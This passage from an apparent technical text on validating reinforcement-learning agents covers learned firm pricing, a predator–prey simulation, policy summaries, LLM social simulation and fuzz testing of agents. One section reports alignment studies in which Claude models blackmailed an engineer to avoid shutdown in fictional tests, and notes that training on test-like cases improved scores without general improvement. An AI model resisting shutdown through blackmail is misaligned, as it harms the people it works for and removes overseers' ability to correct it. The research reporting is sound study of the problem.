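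Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, simulated an economy with 1,000 workers and 100 firms selling consumer goods. Most of these firms adjusted their prices and output by fixed rules, but up to 20 learned what to do, with their profits as the reward and a penalty for bankruptcy. Each learning firm observed how its price compared with the average and whether it had produced too much or too little.

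The modellers knew every equation in this economy, but the model was too large for them to feasibly compute its equilibria in advance. They had to train the firms to find out what the firms would do.

In *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning*, a working paper from the economics research network CESifo, Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues (2026) model learning firms that use a *Q-function*, which estimates the return from taking each action in each situation. When all the learning firms shared one Q-function, they converged on one of three strategies: exploiting market power, predatory pricing, or something close to perfect competition. The strategy depended on how competitive the market was and what share of firms were learning.

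When each learning firm had its own Q-function, the firms split into groups with different strategies, which gave them more market power and higher profits overall without explicit coordination. An economist would want to know this before using the model to study competition policy, but it would not be apparent from the reward function, since the firms were learning to maximise profit whether or not they shared a Q-function. The difference came from that choice, which a reader could easily mistake for a programming convenience.

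The effect on the wider economy is also hard to determine. Brusatin and colleagues found that more learning firms always raised total output. In the model by Delli Gatti and colleagues, output did not consistently rise or fall as the share of learning firms increased. The two groups share several authors and use similar models, so modellers should be wary of treating either result as a general effect of learning.

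### Why nobody can read the weights as rules

Brusatin and colleagues stored their Q-function as a table, which is the most readable form a learned policy can take. The table has a row for each situation and a column for each action. After each step, the program updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The new estimate for action a in situation s is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next situation, s′. The learning rate α, which was 0.1 in this model, is the weight given to the new evidence.

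After training, a firm picks the action with the highest value in the table row for its current state. A modeller can look up the row for a firm with high prices and unsold goods and see whether the firm will cut its prices. A program can also condense the table into rules.

A table also shows which situations training did not cover. In the corridor, the 16 rows with the coin outside cell 5 would still hold their starting values after training, so a reader could see that the agent had learned nothing about them. By contrast, a network outputs an action for every possible input, and the output looks the same whether or not training covered the situation.

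A table for n yes-or-no observations needs 2ⁿ rows, so 30 observations require more than a billion. The number of situations a rule checker has to cover grows in the same way. Brusatin and colleagues kept their table manageable by giving firms only two observations and sorting each into a limited number of bins. The prey's sensors return too many readings for this, which is one reason to use a network.

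If the prey's network has d inputs, each of the 128 units in its first hidden layer has d weights and one added constant, called a *bias*, which makes 128d + 128 parameters. Each of the 128 units in the second layer has 128 weights and a bias, which adds 16,512. Together the two layers hold 128d + 16,640 parameters, or 23,040 if there are 50 inputs, and the output layer adds some more. This is far smaller than a table of 2⁵⁰ rows, because the network uses the same parameters in every situation.

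No single parameter corresponds to a condition such as "predator in view". Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and its bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. Suppose the weight from one sensor reading to one unit is 0.4. A higher reading raises that unit's total, but this may make the prey more likely to turn left in one situation and less likely in another, depending on the other readings and the later weights. To explain what the 0.4 is for, someone would have to work through much of the rest of the network.

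Comparing two networks weight by weight doesn't help much either. If a programmer reorders the units in a hidden layer and moves their connections with them, the weights change places but the prey behaves exactly as before. Two networks can therefore look different and implement the same policy. The weights determine how the prey responds to any observation, and the modeller can print all of them, but still has to run the network to find out what the prey does in a given situation.

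### Writing the intention down

Developers of language models can write out the behaviour they want in ordinary language and train the model on the text, which was not possible for the prey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training. People can usually understand the intended behaviour more easily from a document like this than from a reward function, but the model may still not learn it.

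In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such training carries over to new situations. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

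Training on examples in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma achieved the same improvement, even though these examples looked nothing like the test. The dataset was about 28 times smaller than the large set of test-like examples, and the model trained on it did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also generalised, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%.

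Direct training on test-like cases could also improve the test score without making the model behave much better in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Most of the experiments used example text instead of rewards to train the models, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenarios.

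Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly that written documents can settle what later training leaves open. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications, then gave them all the same behavioural training. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. In the corridor, this would be like telling the agent beforehand that the coin is the goal.

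OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI affected a model's behaviour in closely related tests, but that the effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning. Both results could be right, since the two groups used different models and documents, but a developer can't assume that a document's influence will last.

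## Watching, scoring and comparing simulated runs

A modeller who can't read a policy from its weights can still run it and study what it does. Olmez and colleagues did this by scoring the prey and watching recordings of them.

### What the score leaves out

Their score, which they call task efficiency, applies the reward values to the average totals from fifty test runs:

score = blue spheres − 0.2 × red spheres − captures

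They trained three networks, and tested the one that had trained without a predator both with and without one:

| Training steps | Predator in training | Predator in test | Blue spheres | Red spheres | Captures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 | Yes | Yes | 326.9 | 320.4 | 55.5 | 207.3 |
| 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes | 779.4 | 706.9 | 72.7 | 565.3 |
| 1,000,000 | No | Yes | 1,476.6 | 505.0 | 102.1 | 1,273.5 |
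| 1,000,000 | No | No | 1,455.2 | 491.2 | 0 | 1,356.9 |

In the third row, for example, the score is 1,476.6 − 101.0 − 102.1 = 1,273.5. The prey in this row trained without a predator. They scored more than twice as high as the prey in the second row, which trained with one, even though the predator caught the third-row prey 40% more often. So the score doesn't show whether the prey learned to avoid the predator, and someone choosing by score would pick the prey that had no chance to learn it.

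Olmez and colleagues suggest that the prey in the second row gave up some foraging to avoid the predator. This can't be the whole explanation, because those prey also picked up 40% more red spheres, which have nothing to do with the predator. The prey that trained without a predator took about three blue spheres for every red one, so the network can evidently learn to tell the colours apart. Perhaps the predator made foraging harder to learn in the same number of steps, or that one training run went badly.

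Capture counts alone don't show how well prey evade the predator either, because prey that move around more run into it more often. The prey in the second row suffered 9.3 captures per hundred blue spheres. The prey that had never trained with a predator suffered only 6.9, so they seem better at evasion. But the rates are almost the same, 4.9 and 5.2, when spheres of both colours are counted as a rough measure of ground covered. Prey that hide also touch fewer spheres, so this ratio could miss real avoidance. It would be better to count how often the predator saw a prey agent and how often a capture followed.

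The last two rows are the most informative about behaviour, because they show the same network with and without a predator. The predator barely affected how many blue spheres the prey collected, and chance could easily explain the difference. These prey apparently carried on foraging as if the predator weren't there. Olmez and colleagues conclude that agents can perform relatively well in conditions they never trained for, but these prey did so only because the penalty for a capture is so small.

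### How much fifty runs can show

Sometimes a modeller wants to show that a failure never happens, for example that prey never walk towards a predator in plain view. Suppose that n independent runs contain no such failure. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

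p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For fifty runs the limit is about 6%. To lower it to one in a thousand, the modeller would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. This is one reason to search for failures directly instead of waiting for them.

The limit applies only to the tested network, in situations drawn the same way as the test runs. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of levels with the coin at the right-hand end. To judge what another training run would produce, the modeller has to count each trained network as one observation. If five networks all passed, the exact formula gives a limit of 45%, so nearly half of all training runs might still produce a network that fails.

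### Watching the prey frame by frame

Olmez and colleagues wrote that watching the model run and interpreting what happens was the only way to identify learned behaviours at the time. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Record the run from start to finish.
2. Play it back, noting which experimental condition it belongs to.
3. Follow the predator to see whether it interacts with any prey, or follow the prey if there is no predator.
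4. Pause at each interaction and play it frame by frame.
5. Record what the prey agent does until it has moved away and gone back to foraging.
6. Study the frames, note the behaviours, and compare them with the numerical results to interpret them.

In one recording, a prey agent sees the predator, moves to the far side of the nearest barrier and stays there with its back to the barrier. Olmez and colleagues call this hiding, and say it indicates that prey have learned the predator can't see through barriers. Or the agent may have learned only to turn away from the predator, and a barrier happened to be in its path. It may also have been heading for a blue sphere on the other side.

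The recordings of evasion have similar problems. In one, a prey agent dodges and the predator runs into the barrier behind it. Olmez and colleagues say this might mean that prey have learned how fast predators move, but a predator that steers towards a moving target will sometimes hit a barrier whatever the target has learned.

They also saw two prey agents run in opposite directions as the predator approached. They called this cooperation but warned that it might be a coincidence. Two prey agents that each flee from a predator between them will separate even if neither responds to the other.

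Prey trained without a predator moved in circles until they came close to a blue sphere. Olmez and colleagues suggest that circling helped them find blue spheres and avoid red ones. This is plausible, since turning sweeps an agent's sensors across the floor, but circling could also be what the network does when its sensors detect nothing useful.

The procedure can't distinguish between these explanations because it mostly examines encounters with the predator. To show that prey hide, a modeller would also need to know how often they go behind barriers when no predator is near. The modeller can easily test this in a simulation by saving the state just before a prey agent moves behind a barrier, deleting the predator and running the simulation again from there. If the prey agent still goes behind the barrier, it wasn't hiding. Repeating this for a few hundred encounters would give a rate. The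 paper presents selected examples and doesn't report how common they were.

Observers who don't know which behaviours to expect would also help. Olmez and colleagues had listed hiding and evasion in advance as behaviours they expected, and they describe their own interpretations as subjective. They also say the procedure is time-consuming and may not be practical for more complex models.

They also mapped where the agents spent their time. Prey with the shorter training kept away from the centre, where the predator tended to be, while prey with the longer training crossed most of the floor. A map covers whole runs, so it avoids the problem of selected examples. But poorly trained prey might stay near the walls anyway. A map of prey trained just as briefly without a predator would show whether they do.

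### Choosing which moments to watch

Since nobody can watch an agent in every situation, researchers have developed algorithms that pick a few clips for people to watch. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines such a selection, or *policy summary*, as a fixed number of short sequences of consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them.

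The best-known algorithm is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018. It looks through recorded runs for important states, and shows each one with some of the states before and after it, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. A state's importance is the difference between the agent's Q-values for its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

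HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a moment as the difference between the expected returns of the agent's best and worst actions. For a prey agent on an empty stretch of floor, these might be 6.0 and 5.9, a difference of 0.1. With a predator directly ahead, they might be 6.0 and 5.1, so HIGHLIGHTS would choose that moment because the difference is 0.9. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. The prey was trained with PPO, whose critic estimates the value of states rather than individual actions, so a modeller would have to estimate the Q-values separately.

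User studies have found that these summaries help people judge what agents can do and predict what they will do. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw a summary of an agent in a grid world or an HIV simulator, then predicted its actions in states the summary didn't show. This is a good test because a modeller also wants to know about situations that aren't in the clips. But people's conclusions depend heavily on which examples they see, according to Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) in *SySLLM*.

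Viewers can also misread the clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that, during development of a related method, users sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight. The method therefore fades each clip in and out around the important moment. It also chooses clips that are as different from one another as possible. *I Don't Think So* points out another problem: agents of very different ability may have similar summaries, because the same moments, such as escaping danger, are important for all of them.

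A more serious weakness for validation is that HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own value estimates. An agent that has learned to run right may assign nearly the same value to taking a coin and to running past it. HIGHLIGHTS would then rank the moment when the agent runs past the coin as unimportant and leave it out, although this is the clip the modeller most needs to see.

Admoni and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write summaries instead. A program turned fifty runs of each agent into sentences describing what the agent observed and did, which the model then summarised. According to one summary, an agent usually avoided obstacles but sometimes took unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together. The model's summaries largely agreed with those of six experts. Participants preferred these summaries to video clips and identified agents at least as well with them.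 However, recognising an agent is easier than noticing that it has learned the wrong goal, and a summary can't include anything missing from the sentences.

### Comparing runs with the real world

The checks so far cover what the agent does, but not whether real animals or people do the same. Economists often test this resemblance using *stylised facts*, broad regularities such as people buying less of something when its price rises.

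In *ABIDES-Economist*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) simulated an economy in which households, firms, a central bank and a government can all learn. They took the agents' parameters from earlier research and based the available actions on US data, with hourly wages ranging from the $7.25 minimum to $56.87. They then checked that consumption fell as prices rose and that interest rates rose with inflation. They describe the simulator as a tool for qualitative analysis, not accurate forecasting.

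That caution is justified, because many different policies would pass these tests. Almost any household with a limited budget buys less when prices go up. In one of the experiments, two firms paid similar wages, and a household with twice the skill at the technology firm chose to work more there. The model multiplies wages by skill, so this household earned about twice as much per hour at that firm. The result shows little more than that the household learned to respond to pay.

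A plausible explanation can also hide strange behaviour. When Dwarakanath and colleagues gave the technology firm a positive productivity shock, it lowered its prices and raised its wages, and they explained both as ways to increase consumption and clear its stock. Lower prices make sense, but higher wages would tend to attract more workers, who would produce even more stock. The firm had never trained with such a shock. Under the paper's formula, a shock of this average size every quarter would multiply productivity roughly a thousandfold over the ten simulated years. The higher wages might just be how the network happens to respond to observations far outside its training.

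Matching totals for a whole economy doesn't identify individual behaviour either. Suppose households in a real economy spend 70% of their combined income. A model would match this if every household spent 70% of its income. It would also match if 70% of equally paid households spent everything and the rest saved everything. But if the government gave an extra £100 to a household that spends everything, spending would rise by £100, compared with £70 in the first model. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note more generally in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that several different individual-level mechanisms can explain the same pattern in society.

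One remedy, which ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling, is to require a model to reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different levels. For the prey, the patterns might be how close a predator gets before real fish flee, how much time the fish spend near cover, and how much less they eat when a predator is around. A policy that ignores the predator might match the average amount of food eaten, but would fail these tests. The method works best when the patterns are independent and the modeller didn't use them to design the reward function.

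### Comparing learned agents with written rules

A modeller can also compare learned agents with agents that follow written rules in the same simulation. In Brusatin and colleagues' model, learning firms competed with rule-following ones. A rule-following firm raises its price if it sold out while charging less than the average price, and lowers it if it has unsold goods while charging at least the average. The learning firms received the same two pieces of information, so a reader can compare their responses with a known rule.

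How a single learning firm differed from its rule-following competitors depended on how many firms each consumer visited before buying. When consumers visited only two, the learning firm produced very little and charged far more than its competitors. When they visited five, it charged slightly less than the others and sold much more. In this more competitive market, three or more learning firms sharing a policy charged roughly the market price. The learning firms consistently made higher profits than the rule-following ones.

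These descriptions are easier to check than "hiding" or "cooperation", because Brusatin and colleagues based them on measured prices and sales. The strategies also changed with competition roughly as economic theory suggests. Still, a learning firm that earns higher profits than a firm following a simple rule isn't necessarily realistic, since real firms may behave more like the one following the rule.

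Olmez and colleagues could have added a similar baseline with little work by writing a prey agent that always heads for the nearest blue sphere and ignores the predator. Running it would show how often the predator catches prey that don't try to avoid it.

### Cases with a known answer

Some models have special cases that theorists have already solved, so a modeller can check whether a learning agent finds the solution. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025, in the AAMAS 2026 proceedings) does this with a simulated economy called MARL-BC. MARL-BC extends the real business cycle model, a standard model in which random changes in productivity cause economic fluctuations.

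Households in MARL-BC own capital (K) and supply labour (L) to a firm, which produces output Y = AKᵅL¹⁻ᵅ, where A is the level of technology and α = 0.36 determines how much output depends on capital. At each step, a household decides how much to work and what fraction of its wealth to consume, and it invests the rest. Its reward rises with consumption and leisure.

In the simplest case there is one household, and capital wears out completely after each step, so the household's wealth is just the output Y. Suppose it invests a share s. It then consumes c = (1 − s)Y, and its capital at the next step is K′ = sY. The reward from consumption is log c, so consuming one more unit now adds 1/c. Investing that unit instead adds αY′/K′ to the next step's output Y′, and each unit of that output adds 1/c′ to the reward when the household consumes it. With a discount factor β of 0.95, the household can't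 improve on its choice when the two options are worth the same:

1/c = β × (αY′/K′) × (1/c′)

Substituting (1 − s)Y for c, (1 − s)Y′ for c′ and sY for K′ gives s = αβ = 0.342. The household should therefore consume 65.8% of its wealth, whatever its wealth or the state of technology. The learning household came close to this share after around 10,000 training steps and stayed close to it.

When only 2.5% of capital wears out at each step, there is no exact formula. Gabriele and colleagues instead compared the household with approximate solutions from Dynare, a program economists commonly use for such models. Its choices agreed with Dynare's after 10,000 to 100,000 steps. They then applied a sudden productivity shock and tracked consumption as the economy recovered. The two results were again statistically consistent. This is stronger evidence than matching an average, because the household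 also had to respond correctly to a change.

The next test was the Krusell–Smith model, in which many initially identical households face random spells of unemployment. Krusell and Smith had assumed that total capital at each step depends linearly on total capital at the step before. With 20 learning households, Gabriele and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship (R² above 0.99) without assuming it. Capital changes slowly in this model, so the high R² is weaker evidence than it seems. The learned spending habits were also as expected, with poorer households much more likely to spend extra money.

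The distribution of wealth matched less well. Its Gini index was 0.18 after training, compared with 0.25 in the original model. The index is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one household has nearly everything. Gabriele and colleagues call the two values relatively close, but a researcher studying inequality might disagree.

Gabriele and colleagues then gave households different returns on capital, a kind of variation that the standard models struggle with. Households whose capital earned nothing learned to spend almost all their wealth at each step. This behaviour is sensible, but there was no known solution to compare it with, so confidence in it depends on the simpler cases. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has proved that households learning independently will converge to the right equilibrium in general. They also used a different learning algorithm for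 the larger groups than for the single household, so only the Krusell–Smith comparison tests that algorithm with many households.

A known solution is the closest thing a learned policy has to a specification, so checking the policy against one is mostly verification. The check shows that the household learned what an ideally rational household would do in that model, but real households may behave differently. It can also miss goal misgeneralisation if the solved case is too easy, like the corridor with the coin in cell 5.

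### Choosing a technique to suit the purpose

*Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* also recommends choosing the learning technique by the model's purpose. It suggests reinforcement learning for prediction, where accuracy matters most. For explanation, illustration and developing theory, it recommends transparent techniques, such as decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on others). It also recommends transparent techniques for models that help a group reach a shared understanding, because non-experts have to be able to follow them.

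This advice implies that Olmez and colleagues chose the wrong technique, because their model is illustrative. That seems a little harsh, since they were partly trying to illustrate reinforcement learning itself. But an ecologist who wanted to show how barriers protect prey would do better to write a few rules.

Less evidence supports the recommendation for prediction. Reinforcement learning was the most common technique in the 73 models the review covered, and in 37 of its 38 uses the modellers wanted to represent behaviour more accurately, but the review didn't compare how accurate the techniques turned out to be. Decision trees may also be impractical, because the modellers in the review usually built them from surveys or records of behaviour, and such data may not exist.

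### When the agents are language models

Modellers increasingly use language models to play people in simulations, but disagree about whether human-like output is evidence that the simulation is valid. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that do this and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Most reported only a single run, and none tested sensitivity to the model's settings as thoroughly as the reviewers thought necessary.

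They also argue that even the more rigorous studies often measure the wrong thing. For example, a researcher might simulate a social media platform to find out how a ranking algorithm affects its users, then validate the simulation by checking that the posts read like real ones. But the algorithm's effect depends much more on when and how users respond to each other, which the style of the posts doesn't show.

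Li and Tao (2026) agree in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, pointing out that many different ways of making decisions can produce equally plausible text, so an agent can sound like a voter without responding to incentives as a voter would. They also criticise studies that present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism. Such transcripts have the same weakness as the recordings of the prey, but it is probably worse because language models are so good at producing convincing explanations for what they do.

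Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) are more optimistic. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, they propose using agents to reproduce known experiments on people, then using the same agents to predict the results of new ones. They count a design as validated if its agents show statistically significant effects in the same direction as people do.

In Cross and colleagues' first experiment, an agent sees one player refuse to share money with another, and can pay $2 to take $6 away from the selfish player. Another agent then decides how much money to entrust to this observer. In the original study, people entrusted more to observers who had punished. The simplest agents, which used GPT-4o, punished every time, whereas people varied, so Cross and colleagues gave the agents different personalities to create variation. They also had to prompt agents to think about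 what kind of person their partner was. Agents then sent 22% more money to punishers.

The agents then predicted that people would punish less often if nobody would find out, but that many still would. This is a specific claim that researchers can test on people, which most of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review don't offer.

Reproducing the known results is weaker evidence, because Cross and colleagues added components until the agents matched the human findings, and required only the direction of each effect to match, not its size. The original experiments also date from 2014 and 2016, so GPT-4o's training data may have included their results. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models may repeat material from their training data instead of generating the behaviour within the simulation.

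The second experiment also raises doubts about the new predictions. It concerned cooperation in groups whose members could gossip and exclude people. The design that had passed the first experiment reproduced the effect of gossip, but not the further increase in cooperation when members could also exclude people. To reproduce that increase, Cross and colleagues had to add another prompt asking agents how to maximise their long-term earnings.

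## Searching for failures by automated testing

After fifty runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 6%, so a modeller who worries about rarer failures needs either many more runs or a better way of choosing them. Automated testing can provide both. A test program picks a starting state or a setting of the environment, such as where the predator and the prey begin, and runs the policy from there without interfering. The *test oracle* is whatever then decides whether the run counts as correct or as a failure. In random testing, the program draws every start independently, while in directed testing it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next start.

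### Why random testing misses rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand. The typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need about 330,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall, more than the agent needed for training. Most testers would stop long before that and conclude that it never falls.

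Half-trained agents fail much more often than finished ones, so the researchers trained a network on records from the agent's own training to predict which starting poses lead to a fall. For each run, the test program drew many random poses but used only the one with the highest predicted risk. It typically found a fall after 33 runs. This took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. For a simulated car, the number of runs dropped from about 1,000 to 5.

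The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions, so it could miss a weakness that appeared late in training. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused falls during training was less reliable. One humanoid had learned to handle all of these conditions but still fell from other ones.

A directed search also exaggerates how often an agent fails, because it concentrates on difficult starts. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails in 10% of those and never elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who takes half of 1,000 tests from the hard starts will see about 50 failures, or 5%. Hard starts are 50 times as common in these tests as in ordinary use, so each failure should be weighted by 1/50. The weighted total is about one failure per 1,000 tests, which matches the true rate.

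With this kind of weighting, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs, rather than 510,000 random ones, to estimate a humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three. But if the predictor wrongly marks a dangerous start as safe, the program will rarely try it and the estimate will usually be too low.

### How test programs choose the next test

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a genetic algorithm that creates new tests from old ones. It favours runs with a low reward, runs that a classifier considers likely to contain a failure, and runs in which the agent had only a slight preference between two actions. It then joins the beginning of one run to the end of another where both pass through a similar state, or slightly alters one state and continues from there. The agent might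 never produce a spliced run itself, so STARLA replays the candidates and discards those the agent doesn't follow.

The experiment compared STARLA with random testing on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and in Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With equal numbers of runs, STARLA found 2,367 failures in Cart Pole against 1,789 for random testing, and 466 against 390 in Mountain Car. But the Cart Pole agent failed in about a third of random runs, and the Mountain Car agent in about 13%. The experiment therefore shows that STARLA finds more examples of common failures, but gives little evidence about rare ones.

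*Fuzzing* is an older technique for finding bugs in ordinary software by feeding it large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to learned policies. Their program keeps a pool of starting states and measures how sensitive each one is:

sensitivity(s) = |R(s + Δ) − R(s)|

Here R is the total reward from a run, and Δ is a small random change to the start. The program picks starts in proportion to their sensitivity, alters them and runs the policy from each one. It adds an altered start to the pool if the reward was lower than before, or if the run passed through states unlike those in earlier runs. The second condition, the method's main innovation, was included because new situations might contain new failures.

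Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that measuring novelty did not help MDPFuzz find more failures. The original code had serious bugs. In one task, the pool held the final states of runs instead of their starting states, so many tests began when the run was nearly over. They rebuilt the program and tried it on seven tasks. A simpler version that ignored novelty found at least as many failures on every task, and on six of them the full version spent more time measuring novelty than testing.

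Both versions beat random testing on six tasks but only matched it on the seventh, landing a spacecraft on the Moon. A directed search should have been most useful there, because the agent failed in only about 0.5% of cases.

Reward may be a poor guide to a good agent's weaknesses. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that every successful run in Cart Pole earns the same reward, so a program searching for low rewards cannot detect when it is close to a failure. Their method ignores reward. The modeller specifies which settings make the task hardest, such as a cart that starts near the edge at high speed. The program tests these first, then keeps testing in the largest gap between the settings it has tried.

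They used agents that failed in between 0.06% and 0.23% of random tests, and counted the average number of tests before the first failure:

| Task | Hardest settings first | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz did well in Mountain Car because successful runs near the failures also had low rewards. However, its figure of 96 apparently leaves out 2,000 preparatory runs, which would make the result look better than it was. Lin and colleagues were slightly wrong to expect that the hardest start would be at rest at the bottom of the valley, as the failures were some way to the right of it.

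Testing the hardest settings first works when difficulty causes the failures. It would be less likely to reveal the failure of the CoinRun agent, which ran past coins to the end of the level. A tester trying to make that game harder would add enemies or widen gaps rather than move the coin closer to the start, which makes the game easier.

### A benchmark of five fuzzers

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks. They chose fairly robust agents, which failed in 1.1% of random tests in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and 7.2% in CARLA (a realistic driving simulator). They gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times.

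They used an updated version of MDPFuzz that took account of the replication study. The other four fuzzers put more effort into variety or novelty. CureFuzz looks for states that a network predicts badly, which suggests that they are new. G-Model uses a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, to produce unusual tests. SeqDivFuzz cuts a run short if it resembles earlier ones, and QDFuzz searches for failures across many different kinds of behaviour. The table shows the average number of unique crashes, where a crash includes running out of time:

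| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, largely because it spends no time choosing tests. In MountainCar it ran about 627,000 tests, compared with 446,000 for MDPFuzz and 87,000 for SeqDivFuzz. CARLA is so slow that each method ran only about 2,000 tests, so choosing them well mattered more. MDPFuzz led there, but its lead is uncertain because the standard deviation of its results across repetitions was 55% of the mean.

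These counts also overstate how varied the crashes are. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the starting point or the path differed, so a car that hits the same wall from two nearby positions counts as two crashes. They therefore also grouped the crashes by behaviour. In CARLA, the 291 crashes from MDPFuzz formed only two groups, while the 157 from random testing formed about six and the 188 from G-Model about ten. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz and random testing each found about 16 groups and MDPFuzz found 13, but the other three fuzzers found only two.

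The number of groups is more useful than the number of crashes to a modeller who wants to know what an agent does wrong, because a fuzzer that has found one crash can produce many more by altering the start slightly. This may also explain why MDPFuzz looks much better here than in the results of Lin and colleagues, who stopped at the first failure.

A fuzzer can also search for varied failures from the start. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2026), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, search for scenarios that are likely to cause a failure and unlike one another. They found up to 83% more unique failures in a self-driving car than an earlier tool that searched only for likely failures. Running several fuzzers should also help, because those in the benchmark rarely found crashes from the same starting points.

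### What the validity check excludes

A fuzzer can generate impossible tests, such as a car that starts too close to a wall to stop. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same situation. Their second policies failed none of the random tests for MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and 2.5% of those for CARLA.

This check is good at removing impossible tests, but it also removes every solvable test that both policies fail. Agents trained in similar environments may well share a weakness. If a tester moved the coin in CoinRun, a second agent trained on the same levels would probably run past it too, and the check would discard the failure even though the coin could be reached.

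Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by first searching for a sequence of actions that completes the task. In their study of Super Mario Bros., the search backs up and tries different actions whenever Mario dies. The tester then starts the agent on the successful route, at or near the places where the search had to back up. Every test is therefore solvable, whether or not other trained agents can solve it. In CoinRun, finding a route to the coin would show that the agent could have reached it.

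### The oracle problem

Testers disagree about what counts as a failure, even for events that seem easy to define, such as a fall or a collision. Lin and colleagues count a Cart Pole run as a failure if the pole tips more than 12 degrees. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat a fallen pole as a normal way for a run to end, and count a failure only if the cart leaves the track, because that could cause damage. An agent that always dropped the pole in the middle of the track would therefore fail every test in the first study and pass every test in the second.

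A test for unintended behaviour is much harder to code. The prey's modellers wanted it to evade predators, but a capture alone can't count as a failure, because a predator will sometimes catch even very evasive prey. Low reward can't replace such a test, because unintended behaviour can earn a high reward. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that earns more by ignoring stop signs, since it arrives sooner. A search for low rewards would lead away from such behaviour.

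In CoinRun the reward would be an adequate oracle, but only if the test program moves the coin rather than varying only the enemies and the terrain. Moving the coin won't help if the oracle checks only whether the agent dies or gets stuck. The benchmark's tests check for falls, collisions and tasks not completed in time, so they mostly find incompetence, and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can pass all of them.

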